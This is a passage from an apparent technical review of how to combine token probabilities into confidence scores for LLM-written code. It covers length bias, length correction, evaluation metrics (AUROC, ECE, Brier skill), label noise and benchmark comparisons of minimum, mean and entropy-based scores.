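| Lowest-10% average | 0.768 | 0.950 | 0.968 | 0.950 |

The product of the token probabilities shrinks exponentially with program length. If the typical token probability stays the same, making a program ten times as long raises the product to the tenth power. The lower probability is correct, because a longer program has more places where the model could have written something else, including something equally good. Comparing the products of a short and a long program is therefore mostly a comparison of their lengths.

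The two means have the opposite problem, because a single error affects them less as the program gets longer. A's geometric mean overtakes B's once the programs reach 56 tokens, even though A's weak token still has the same probability. Halving one probability in a 400-token program lowers the geometric mean by only 0.17%.

The minimum and the lowest-5 average don't dilute the error, and both still prefer B at 400 tokens. Their difficulty is that a longer program has more chances to contain an improbable token. Suppose that each token has a 1% chance of falling below some cut-off, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

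$$1 - 0.99^{T}$$

which is 33% for 40 tokens and 98% for 400. With a fixed cut-off on the minimum, nearly every long program would fail, correct or not. To keep the rate at 33% for 400 tokens, the cut-off would have to be so low that only one token in a thousand falls below it. A simple remedy is to compare each program's minimum with those of other programs of about the same length.

Selecting a fixed share of the tokens, such as the lowest 10%, avoids the problem of extra chances because the number of selected tokens grows with the program. But it brings back dilution, because A's weak token is now one of 40 instead of one of four. A fixed $k$ and a fixed share fail in different ways, so a description of a lowest-k score is incomplete unless it specifies which one is used.

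Padding can also change a score without changing what the program does. Adding 40 tokens of predictable boilerplate, each with a probability of 0.999, to the 40-token version of A lowers the product slightly, from 0.068 to 0.065. It raises the geometric mean from 0.935 to 0.966 and the average from 0.968 to 0.983. The minimum stays at 0.10. *U-Space* (2026) describes a similar experiment on written reasoning, which kept the question and answer fixed and lengthened the reasoning between them without adding information that should affect the model's certainty. Some uncertainty scores rose and others fell, which the paper attributes to their aggregation rules.

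### Length bias in practice

Chen and colleagues did better than a random choice of Codex program by choosing the one with the highest average logprob, which is equivalent to choosing by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Choosing by the summed logprob, which is equivalent to using their product, could be slightly worse than choosing at random.

A likely reason is that the sum favours short programs. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.36 for a 20-token program and 0.13 for a 40-token program. A stub that skips half of the task could therefore score higher than a complete solution, even if the model was equally confident in every token of both. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the result, because all the candidates were answers to the same problem.

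Dividing by the length can also overcorrect. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) studied systems in which a small model answers first and a larger model takes over when the small model's confidence falls below a threshold. The paper compared the sum of the logprobs, their average and several quantiles as measures of confidence. It tested Google's FLAN-T5 models on language tasks such as translation and question answering, not on code.

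On French-to-English translation, scoring by the sum mostly sent long outputs to the larger model, while scoring by the average mostly sent short ones. Length had some value as a signal because the longest translations often got stuck in a loop, such as one about a David Bowie album that ended in "a little bit a little bit". An ideal rule, which knew how much the larger model would improve each translation, also favored sending longer outputs, but less strongly than the sum did.

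Gupta and colleagues also found that the small model's token probabilities tended to rise over the course of an output. Virk and colleagues saw the same in code summaries, where the later tokens had very high probabilities and were overconfident. A longer output has more of these late tokens, which raises its average probability even if the output is no better. Virk and colleagues tried scoring only the first tokens of each summary, which were better calibrated. That seems risky for programs, because a bug in the last line matters as much as one in the first.

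The table gives some of Gupta and colleagues' results. Each figure is the percentage change in the system's overall quality, across all possible thresholds, compared with passing on answers at random. The learned rule is a small neural network that takes the quantiles, the sum and the average as inputs.

| Task | Sum | Average | Minimum | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
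| Questions in Swahili | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.7 | +5.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| French-to-English translation | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 |

No fixed formula did well everywhere, and the best one for the Swahili questions tied for the worst on trivia. The learned rule was the most consistent, although the plain sum beat it on Swahili. The learned rule had an advantage over the fixed formulas because it trained on examples that showed when the larger model would help.

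The sum and the minimum give similar results in every row. This makes sense for short outputs, because the least probable token usually contributes most of the sum. The weak token accounts for 85% of the summed logprob in the 40-token version of A but 36% in the 400-token version, so the two scores should agree less on long programs. Code is often much longer than the answer to a trivia question, so we can't assume the table shows which formula works best for code without testing them on code.

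### Correcting a score for length

If the bias is regular, we can measure and subtract it. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) first measured it. They had Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, translate texts, summarise news articles and solve school maths problems, then fitted a straight line to each uncertainty score as a function of output length. On German-to-English translation, with rescaled scores and lengths, the slope was +0.445 for the product, −0.076 for perplexity and −0.113 for mean token entropy. Longer outputs therefore looked more uncertain by the product but less uncertain by the other two scores, which are supposed to be free of length effects. Their bias was much smaller than the product's, but it was statistically significant in most cases.

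Their correction keeps only the part of the score that the length doesn't predict:

$$u' = u - (\alpha T + \beta)$$

Here $u$ is the uncertainty score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. Fitting the line doesn't require knowing which outputs are correct.

The same subtraction works for a confidence score. Suppose the line fitted to a set of programs is $0.94 + 0.0001\,T$ for the geometric mean. A 40-token program with a score of 0.95 is then 0.006 above what its length predicts, and a 400-token program with a score of 0.97 is 0.010 below. The correction therefore ranks the short program above the long one, reversing the order of the raw scores.

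Removing all trace of length is right only if length has nothing to do with quality. This was roughly true of the translations, where the length of the output mainly depends on the length of the original text. It was not true of the maths problems, where longer answers were wrong more often, presumably because harder problems need more steps. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues also fit a line to the quality of the outputs, $\delta T + \gamma$, and put the real trend back:

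$$u'' = u - (\alpha T + \beta) - (\delta T + \gamma)$$

The last bracket is subtracted because higher quality should mean lower uncertainty. This version needs some outputs with known quality to fit the second line.

They measured the benefit with a ratio that is 0 when discarding the most uncertain outputs works no better than discarding at random, and 1 when it works perfectly. On the maths problems, the correction improved the ratio by 0.09 for perplexity and 0.08 for mean token entropy, but did not improve it for the product. This may be because the product already gave long answers worse scores, and long answers were in fact worse, whereas perplexity gave them better scores. On translation, where length was only weakly related to quality, correcting the product improved the ratio by 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the quality measure.

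Vashurin and colleagues did not test code. Maths is probably the closer comparison, because harder programming problems, like harder maths problems, tend to need longer solutions. The version that keeps the real trend therefore seems the better starting point. A straight line may be too simple, though. For example, the chance that a solution contains at least one token with a very low probability rises quickly with length at first, then levels off near 100%.

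### Checking whether a score only measures length

The link between length and difficulty creates another problem. A score can appear to predict correctness when it only measures how long the program is. Consider 200 made-up programs of two lengths:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 80 | 20 |
| 400 tokens | 40 | 60 |

Suppose a "confidence score" ignores the probabilities and gives every short program a higher value than every long one. Of the 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs of one correct and one incorrect program, the correct program is shorter in 4,800 and longer in 800. The other 4,000 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600 = 0.71. But it is only 0.5 among the 40-token programs alone, and also among the 400-token programs alone.

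Length alone can do even better than this on real outputs. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), output length had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 across eight models on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. But it also transferred worse than the other signals, with its AUROC falling by between 0.079 and 0.220 on benchmarks other than the one used to fit it. A confidence score that predicts well because of length could become less accurate in the same way when the tasks change.

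The first step in checking whether a confidence score reflects more than length is to calculate the AUROC of the token count alone, treating shorter programs as more confident. If the confidence score does no better, the token probabilities may be adding nothing. The second step is to sort the programs into bands of similar length and calculate the score's AUROC within each band. A score that reflects more than length should stay above 0.5 in most bands. The bands must be narrow enough to remove most of the variation in length, but each needs a fair number of both correct and incorrect programs. *U-Space* calls this length-matched evaluation and notes that it is still observational, which is why the researchers also lengthened the reasoning directly.

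With too few programs for bands, a partial correlation can do a similar job. If $s$ is the score, $c$ is correctness (1 or 0) and $T$ is length, the correlation between score and correctness with length held constant is

$$r_{sc \cdot T} = \frac{r_{sc} - r_{sT}\,r_{cT}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sT}^2)(1 - r_{cT}^2)}}$$

Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.30 with correctness and −0.50 with length, and correctness has a correlation of −0.40 with length. The partial correlation between score and correctness, controlling for length, is then 0.13, less than half the original 0.30. Partial correlation removes only the linear effect of length.

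*The First Token Knows* (2026) uses the same method to test the reverse, whether a score still depends on length after holding correctness constant. The score comes from the start of a model's answer to a factual question, and its raw correlation with answer length was between −0.11 and −0.25. On the PopQA question set, holding correctness constant reduced the correlation from −0.16 to −0.02 for a Llama model and from −0.13 to −0.03 for a Mistral model. Most of the length effect there came from wrong answers being longer. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for both models, so the score still depended partly on length.

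The measure of correctness can also have a length bias. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that when the score and the measure of correctness share a bias, the AUROC is consistently wrong, not just noisier, and can make one method look better than another when it isn't. Tests are less prone to length bias than measures of text similarity because they run the program and don't look at its length. However, a limit on output length can introduce this bias into tests, because it cuts off long programs and makes them fail even if the code up to that point was good.

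Whether to remove the effect of length depends on how the score will be used. If it will rank programs for the same mix of tasks that produced the data, length is useful information, and a model can take both the score and the token count as inputs. If the tasks will change, it is safer to correct for length, or at least to rely on results within length bands. When the score is used to choose between several programs for the same problem, length no longer indicates which problem is harder, so a score that works across problems may not help.

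## Measuring whether a score tracks correctness

Anyone who wants to rely on a confidence score has to test it on their own model and tasks, because developers rarely publish calibration results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found none in the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

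Checking whether a score tracks correctness requires a few hundred tasks like the ones the score will be used for. The user generates a program for each task, with the same settings as in normal use, and saves the token probabilities. The user then runs each program against tests the model hasn't seen and labels it 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise. The last step is to compute each program's score and compare the scores with the labels. If the user chooses a formula or a selection of tokens based on this comparison, the choice needs to be confirmed on other tasks.

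### Does the score rank programs correctly?

AUROC measures discrimination. If $s^+$ is the score of a random correct program and $s^-$ the score of a random incorrect one, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A score that gives every correct program 0.99 and every incorrect one 0.98 has a perfect AUROC of 1, even though 0.98 is far too high as a probability of correctness for the incorrect programs.

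Accuracy at a given coverage is closer to how people use a score. The user accepts the share $c$ of programs with the highest scores and checks how many of them work. If $T_c$ is the set of accepted programs and $y_i$ is the label of program $i$, then

$$A(c) = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{i \in T_c} y_i$$

Plotting this accuracy for every $c$ gives a coverage curve, which should rise as the user accepts fewer programs. On MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks, Rathnasuriya and Yang found that CodeLlama's accuracy rose from 46.0% for all programs to 65.8% for the 10% with the highest average token probability. OpenCoder's went from 71.2% to 71.1%. OpenCoder's accepted programs were still more likely to work than CodeLlama's, but only because OpenCoder writes better code. Accuracy at one coverage level therefore doesn't show whether the score tracks correctness unless it is compared with accuracy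 at full coverage.

### Are the values right?

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the programs into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width. In each bin $B_m$ it compares the share of correct programs with the average score, then averages the gaps over all $N$ programs:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to state its confidence in answers to general-knowledge questions, and the ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. Most stated values were at a few points such as 95 and 100, so moving a bin boundary moved many answers at once. Average token probabilities also cluster near the top of their range.

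The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score $\hat{p}_i$ and the label:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, but how low it can easily get depends on the pass rate $r$. Giving every program the score $r$ already achieves $B_{\text{ref}} = r(1-r)$. The Brier skill score measures the improvement over that:

$$\text{Skill} = \frac{B_{\text{ref}} - B}{B_{\text{ref}}}$$

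A perfect score has a skill of 1, but modest values can be respectable. Spiess and colleagues point out that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the news site FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for its World Cup predictions. A negative value can come from a useless score or from a useful one on the wrong scale. For GPT-3.5's line completions, the average token probability had a skill of −0.87, which rose to +0.08 after Platt scaling, a method that fits a curve from raw scores to probabilities.

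This is also why *Code Is More Than Text* reports no ECE or Brier score. Its scores are based on ranks and are not meant as probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, but AUROC seems the better place to start for a raw score, because rescaling that keeps the order can fix a bad scale but can't improve the ranking.

### A worked example, and the single-bin trap

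Suppose a model writes ten programs, seven of them correct, and every program scores 0.95. All ten are in one bin, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25. The Brier score is

$$\frac{7 \times 0.05^2 + 3 \times 0.95^2}{10} = 0.2725$$

The reference is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the skill is about −0.30. Changing every score to 0.70 reduces the ECE to zero, but the score still doesn't distinguish any program from any other.

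The score in the third row of the table can help distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. It gives 0.90 to five programs, all correct, and 0.50 to the other five, of which two are correct.

| Score | ECE | Brier | Skill | AUROC | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.2725 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 70% |
| All 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 | 70% |
| Five at 0.90, five at 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.13 | +0.38 | 0.86 | 100% |

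When scores are tied, the 70% is the average result of choosing five at random. The constant 0.70 beats the only useful score in the table if we judge by ECE alone.

When a raw score has almost no relation to correctness, Platt scaling maps every program to roughly the overall pass rate. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse" and leave out the ECE of rescaled scores whenever the skill is below 0.05. Lin and colleagues instead check the bin coverage, the number of the ten bins that contain at least one program, and ignore both the ECE and the Brier score when it is 1.

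The bin-coverage check is quick but can mislead. Scores of 0.699 and 0.701 fill two bins but are still collapsed. Raw averages between 0.9 and 1 all fall in the top bin, so they can fail the check even if they rank programs well. The check makes sense only for scores that have been converted into probabilities, and even for those the skill score is more informative.

### What counts as correct

Some studies count a program as correct only if it exactly matches a reference solution, although many working programs differ from it. Across the models and tasks Spiess and colleagues studied, the raw scores were well calibrated only for exact matches in line completion. This is expected because token probabilities estimate which text comes next. Exact-match labels therefore make token probabilities look better at predicting working code than they are.

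Labels can also be too generous. One of Lin and colleagues' labels, "edit progress", counts a revision as correct if it is closer to the reference than the original code was, even if the bug is still there.

Which confidence score ranks best can depend on how correctness is measured. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence methods on question-answering datasets, where several automatic measures of correctness are in common use. The minimum token log-probability was among the three best methods on 12.5% of the datasets under the paper's reference measure, and on 50% when the measure was chosen to favor it. The paper recommends tasks with an exact check, such as code with unit tests. Whatever the check is, the user should choose it before looking at the scores.

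Tests also mislabel some code, and how often depends heavily on the benchmark. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of a program-repair benchmark and found that 19.78% of the patches that had passed the original tests were wrong. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) checked 216 patches that had passed its tests but differed from the reference solution. When submitted to the full hidden tests on LeetCode, a programming-exercise site, only four (1.85%) failed.

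If labels are wrong at random with probability $p$, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the measured AUROC becomes

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1 - 2p) + p$$

With 10% wrong labels, a true AUROC of 0.75 would appear as 0.70. This version of the formula fits data with about as many correct as incorrect programs. A more general one uses the share $a$ of passing programs that are actually wrong and the share $b$ of failing programs that are actually right:

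$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} - 0.5 = (1 - a - b)(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

The error rate in *SWE-ABS* would also turn 0.75 into 0.70, while the one in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* would hardly matter.

Both formulas assume that labeling errors are unrelated to the score, which is doubtful for weak tests. A broken program that passes them often fails only on an edge case, so it may look like ordinary code and have high token probabilities. The test suite then labels a high-scoring wrong program as correct, which could make the measured AUROC too high instead of too low. Something similar happened in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, where answer length alone competed well with real confidence methods under text-overlap labels but came last when another language model judged correctness.

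Two easy checks help find faulty tests. Running each program's tests several times exposes flaky tests, and running them on the reference solution exposes broken ones. Spiess and colleagues dropped about 75 problems from the MBPP benchmark because the reference solutions failed the tests.

### Pass rates and sample sizes

Label errors distort the results more when few programs are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are correct, and the tests mislabel a random 10% of both the correct and the incorrect programs. Then 90 correct and 90 incorrect programs pass, so half of the programs labeled correct are actually incorrect, and a true AUROC of 0.75 is measured as 0.62.

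Low pass rates also make the Brier score look good. CodeLlama solved only 75 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a benchmark that uses software libraries more heavily. Rathnasuriya and Yang measured a Brier score of 0.061 there for its average token probability after Platt scaling, against 0.248 on MBPP+, but the skill was about 0.001 on both. They left BigCodeBench out of their AUROC comparison because several models had so few passing programs. Very high pass rates leave too few failures instead. A model that solves 95% of HumanEval's 164 tasks fails only about eight.

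The usual benchmarks are so small that AUROC estimates are imprecise even with a reasonable mix of correct and incorrect solutions. OpenCoder failed 36 tasks on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with stronger tests, and the geometric mean of its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.63. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.10 by a standard approximation, so the true value could be close to guessing or above 0.7.

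Coverage figures are even less certain because they use only part of the data. CodeLlama's 65.8% at 10% coverage means that 25 of 38 programs worked. The 95% Wilson interval, which remains reliable for proportions in small samples, runs from 50% to 79%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this interval or a Bayesian one over the common textbook formula. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The textbook formula also gives an interval of zero width when every answer is correct.

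AUROC isn't a simple proportion, so researchers usually bootstrap it. They draw tasks at random with replacement, recompute the AUROC, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much it varies. All programs for a task must stay together, and a task drawn twice must count twice. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* that their code merged repeated tasks, so they make no claims about statistical significance. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for accuracy were also too narrow in small samples, so it seems wise to treat a bootstrap interval as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

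To compare two scores, the user should bootstrap the difference between their AUROCs. Rathnasuriya and Yang did this for OpenCoder's average token probability before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. On all 378 MBPP+ tasks, the AUROC changed by −0.014, with an interval from −0.091 to +0.065. Comparing two formulas on the same programs should give a narrower interval because the passes and failures are identical, but a 0.01 lead on one benchmark is still weak evidence.

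### Different tasks or the same task

With one program per task, a score can do well just by separating easy tasks from hard ones. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting the first right nine times and the second right once. Every answer to the first question scores 1, and every answer to the second scores 0. The AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5 because all ten answers have the same score.

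Both numbers are correct. The first is useful for deciding which tasks need a human, and the second for choosing between several programs for one task.

Zhou and colleagues tested four token-based scores on maths and science questions, using five models. All four scores were better at separating easy questions from hard ones than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For four of the five models, the average log of the maximum softmax probability was close to guessing or worse at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

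Good calibration doesn't ensure that a score can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on maths and other reasoning questions. The model's own rating of its answer as 0 or 1 had the lowest calibration error after rescaling, 0.005, but identified the correct answer in a correct–incorrect pair only 52.2% of the time. The geometric mean of the token probabilities had the highest error, 0.090, but identified the correct answer 59.0% of the time.

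The pattern may be different for code. Miglani and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder write eight programs for each of 180 problems, and its log-probability had an average within-problem AUROC of 0.703. Rathnasuriya and Yang reported an AUROC of 0.622 across MBPP+ tasks for the 7-billion-parameter version of that model. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but they don't suggest that log-probability predicts correctness only by identifying hard tasks.

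A within-task figure covers only problems with both a passing and a failing program. Only 56 of the 180 problems had both, so the 0.703 leaves out every problem the model always or never solved. The figure also depends on how problems are weighted. Miglani and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, weight each problem equally. Taubenfeld and colleagues pool all pairs of one passing and one failing program, so with eight programs per problem, a problem with four passes would contribute 16 pairs and one with seven passes only 7.

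When there is only one program per task, comparing programs from equally difficult tasks can partially substitute for comparing programs within a task. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does this for confidence that models state in words, and finds an average AUROC of 0.74 with difficulty held constant. For code, the share of other models that solve a task could measure its difficulty.

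## Which combination best separates correct from incorrect code

In most comparisons on whole programs, a score that uses only one or a few of the least certain tokens ranks correct programs above incorrect ones better than an average over every token does. Short database queries are an exception, because the product of all the token probabilities works well there. Edits made in response to a code review are another, because the two means rank them better than the minimum does.

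### The minimum against the geometric mean

*Functional Entropy* has the broadest comparison, covering GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three Gemini 2.5 models on 1,711 problems. The 1,055 Python problems are from competitive-programming sites and range from easy to hard. The 386 Java problems are translations of short exercises from MBPP, and the 270 SQL problems require a query that answers a question about a database. Each model wrote one program per problem using greedy decoding, and a SQL query counted as correct if its output matched that of a reference query.

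The table shows AUROCs. The last column uses ten extra programs per problem.

| Language | Model | Pass rate | Geometric mean | Minimum | Minimum negentropy | Functional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.580 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.829 |
| Python | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.691 | 0.773 | 0.766 | 0.857 |
| Python | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.67 | 0.761 | 0.783 | 0.797 | 0.857 |
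| Python | GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.729 | 0.705 | 0.768 | 0.855 |
| Python | GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.757 | 0.738 | 0.779 | 0.859 |
| Java | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.588 | 0.618 | 0.644 | 0.662 |
| Java | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.551 | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| Java | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.48 | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.674 | 0.701 |
| Java | GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.638 | 0.647 | 0.653 | 0.686 |
| Java | GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.572 | 0.599 | 0.632 | 0.695 |
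| SQL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.529 | 0.602 | 0.623 | 0.745 |
| SQL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 | 0.554 | 0.628 | 0.654 | 0.674 |
| SQL | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.24 | 0.658 | 0.641 | 0.712 | 0.745 |
| SQL | GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.646 | 0.679 | 0.706 | 0.775 |
| SQL | GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.678 | 0.672 | 0.687 | 0.840 |

The minimum token probability beats the geometric mean in 11 of the 15 rows, and its leads are larger than the geometric mean's. On Gemini 2.5 Pro in Python, the minimum has an AUROC of 0.762 and the geometric mean 0.580. The geometric mean's largest lead is on GPT-4o, where its AUROC is 0.729 and the minimum's is 0.705. Its two leads in SQL are 0.017 and 0.006. With 270 problems, the margin of error on a single AUROC is about ±0.08, so leads that small are very weak evidence of a real difference.

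Minimum token negentropy does better still. It scores a program by its most uncertain position, measured by the entropy over the few most likely tokens there. It beats the geometric mean in all 15 rows and is the best of the five single-program scores in 12 of them. The two scores missing from the table, the probability margin and the average negentropy, average over every position and do about as well as the geometric mean.

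Negentropy may have an advantage over the minimum because it is sensitive to near-ties. In the earlier example of two positions where the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, the negentropy over the top five tokens is 0.57 with one alternative and 0.77 with fifty. Near-ties may be more likely to lead to incorrect code than probability spread over many alternatives, but the paper includes no test of this explanation.

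In the same data, choosing a score by its calibration error would mean choosing the wrong one. On Gemini 2.5 Pro in Python, the geometric mean has an ECE of only 0.015, compared with 0.824 for the minimum. The geometric mean's ECE is low because 91% of the programs were correct and it gave nearly every program a value close to 0.91. The minimum was much better at finding the failures, even though its values were on the wrong scale.

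### What ten extra programs add

For the last column of the table, the model writes ten more programs for the same problem at temperature 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compares programs and judges whether they would produce the same output for every valid input. Programs that it judges equivalent go into one cluster. If $P(C)$ is the share of the 11 programs in cluster $C$, the confidence score is

$$1 - \frac{-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C)}{\log 11}$$

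The entropy score is 1 if all 11 programs are equivalent and 0 if no two are. With clusters of eight, two and one, it is 0.68. A simpler measure, the functional equivalence rate, is the share of the ten extra programs that match the original. In the same example, the rate is 0.7 if the original is in the cluster of eight and 0 if it is in the cluster of one. The entropy score is 0.68 in both cases because it measures how much the model's programs for a problem vary, regardless of which one is the original.

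In Python, these methods reach AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87. Minimum negentropy scores 0.06 to 0.09 lower than functional entropy there because it looks at only one program, and that difference is large enough to matter. The gap mostly disappears in Java, where minimum token probability had the highest AUROC of any method in the paper for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 0.705. In SQL, the gap ranges from 0.02 to 0.15.

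The extra accuracy requires generating ten more programs and calling the judge, although five extra programs give results within 0.01 to 0.02 of those from ten in most cases. When the researchers ran the programs, 93 to 97% of the clusters contained only programs with matching results, so the judge rarely grouped programs that differ. It was worse at recognising equivalent programs, and wrongly separated 10 to 18% of those written in Python.

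An alternative that takes less compute is to ask the model whether its program is correct and record the probability it gives to the answer "True". In Python, this probability had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.83 and beat minimum negentropy for four of the five models. In Java, its AUROC fell to 0.53 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.55 for Flash-Lite, so the method seems too erratic to use without checking.

### Mean and top-5 entropy on open models

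*Code Is More Than Text* studies a similar question with five open-weight models, using full-vocabulary entropy. It uses only Python problems, with 1,000 introductory and 1,000 interview-level problems from the APPS collection, 500 from MBPP and all 164 from HumanEval. The table gives each model's AUROC averaged over the four sets.

| Model | Mean entropy | Highest entropy | Top-5 entropy | Similarity of ten programs | Self-written tests |
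|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.657 | 0.632 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.504 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.700 | 0.745 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.623 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.616 | 0.738 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.483 | 0.542 | 0.588 | 0.689 | 0.751 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.547 | 0.551 | 0.673 | 0.669 | 0.764 |

Top-5 entropy beats mean entropy in all 20 combinations of model and problem set, which is the most consistent result in any of these studies. Some of the differences are large. For Devstral on the introductory APPS problems, the AUROC is 0.491 with mean entropy and 0.701 with top-5 entropy.

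Averaging over five positions matters as much as ignoring the easy tokens. Across the five models, the average AUROC is 0.563 for the mean entropy, 0.583 for the single highest entropy and 0.655 for the top-5 average, so most of the improvement comes from going from one position to five. This fits the paper's argument that a single spike can be noise, but it is slightly at odds with the strong results for single-position scores in *Functional Entropy*. Nobody has compared the top-5 average with minimum negentropy on the same programs. None of the scores in the top-5 paper is clearly the minimum token probability, so its results don't show how entropy compares with that either.

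AUROC differs between models about as much as between formulas. On the introductory APPS problems, mean entropy has an AUROC of 0.694 for Qwen3-14B and 0.450 for Qwen3-32B. The second figure is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 1,000 problems are too many for that to be bad luck. A team that chose mean entropy based on the smaller model and then upgraded to the larger one would have a score that ranked incorrect code above correct code slightly more often than not. The AUROC of top-5 entropy also falls, from 0.813 to 0.573, but stays above 0.5.

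The researchers repeated the test in other languages with Qwen3-Coder-30B and HumanEval-X, which has versions of the HumanEval problems in several languages.

| Score | C++ | Java | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.543 | 0.624 | 0.510 | 0.582 |
| Highest entropy | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.660 | 0.612 |
| Top-5 entropy | 0.648 | 0.690 | 0.673 | 0.625 |
| Similarity of several programs | 0.572 | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.597 |

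The advantage over mean entropy holds in all four languages. Top-5 entropy's lead over the single highest entropy ranges from −0.001 to 0.013, which is negligible on a benchmark this small.

Top-5 entropy also ran faster on HumanEval with Qwen3-14B, taking 2.29 seconds per problem, compared with 7.10 seconds for generating ten programs and measuring their similarity. The two methods have equal AUROCs on Qwen3-14B, but averaged over all five models, similarity has the higher AUROC, at 0.680 compared with 0.655 for top-5 entropy.

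If code can be run safely, a better use of extra time is to have the model write ten tests and count how many its own program passes. This took 3.06 seconds and had a higher average AUROC than top-5 entropy for every model. Token entropy adds little once these tests are included. The paper's combined score, which uses entropy, self-written tests and the similarity of ten plain-language solution plans, had an AUROC of 0.748 for Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP. Leaving out entropy lowered this to 0.746, while leaving out the tests lowered it to 0.617. Entropy is weaker for that model on MBPP than on any other set except HumanEval, so it could contribute more elsewhere.

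### Code revisions and the scale of a score

When a model edits existing code, most of the output is copied from the input, so we would expect averages to do badly. Lin and colleagues tested this with 14 open models on 777 bugs, 1,041 security vulnerabilities and 900 code review comments. Before any calibration, they measured how far apart the scores of correct and incorrect revisions were and how well each score ranked the revisions.

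The Wasserstein distance measures separation as the average distance that the scores of the correct revisions would have to move to have the same distribution as those of the incorrect ones. Kendall's rank correlation measures the quality of the ranking and is 0 when the ranking is useless. The ranges are across models, and the distances given for the two means hold for most models.

| Task and label | Distance, minimum | Distance, two means | Rank correlation, minimum | Rank correlation, two means |
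|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, exact match | 0.13–0.26 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.26–0.45 | 0.13–0.39 |
| Bugs, edit progress | 0.13–0.20 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.24–0.37 | 0.18–0.32 |
| Vulnerabilities, edit progress | 0.04–0.18 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.31 | 0.04–0.27 |
| Vulnerabilities, checks passed | 0.02–0.08 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.18 | 0.03–0.12 |
| Code review, exact match | 0.15–0.26 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.25–0.48* | 0.32–0.49 |
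| Code review, edit progress | 0.12–0.23 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.22–0.39* | 0.31–0.45 |

\* Range for the minimum, the lowest-k average and the attention-weighted score together.
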